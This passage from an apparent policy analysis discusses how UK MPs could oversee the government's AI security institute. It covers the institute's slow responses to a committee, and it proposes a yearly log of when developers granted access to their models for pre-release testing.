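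Parliament can look for such problems only if the institute responds to it. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the institute appeared in public on 13 October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four developers had given evidence. Outside evaluators face a related difficulty. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe.

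MPs could more easily detect whether the institute depends too much on developers by asking it for a yearly list of major model releases. For each release, the list would give the date the institute asked for access, the date it received the model, and any refusal or restriction. It would not reveal jailbreaks or trade secrets. A developer that repeatedly gave access only two days before launch would have to explain why, and MPs could check whether the institute was more lenient with the companies that gave it the most time.
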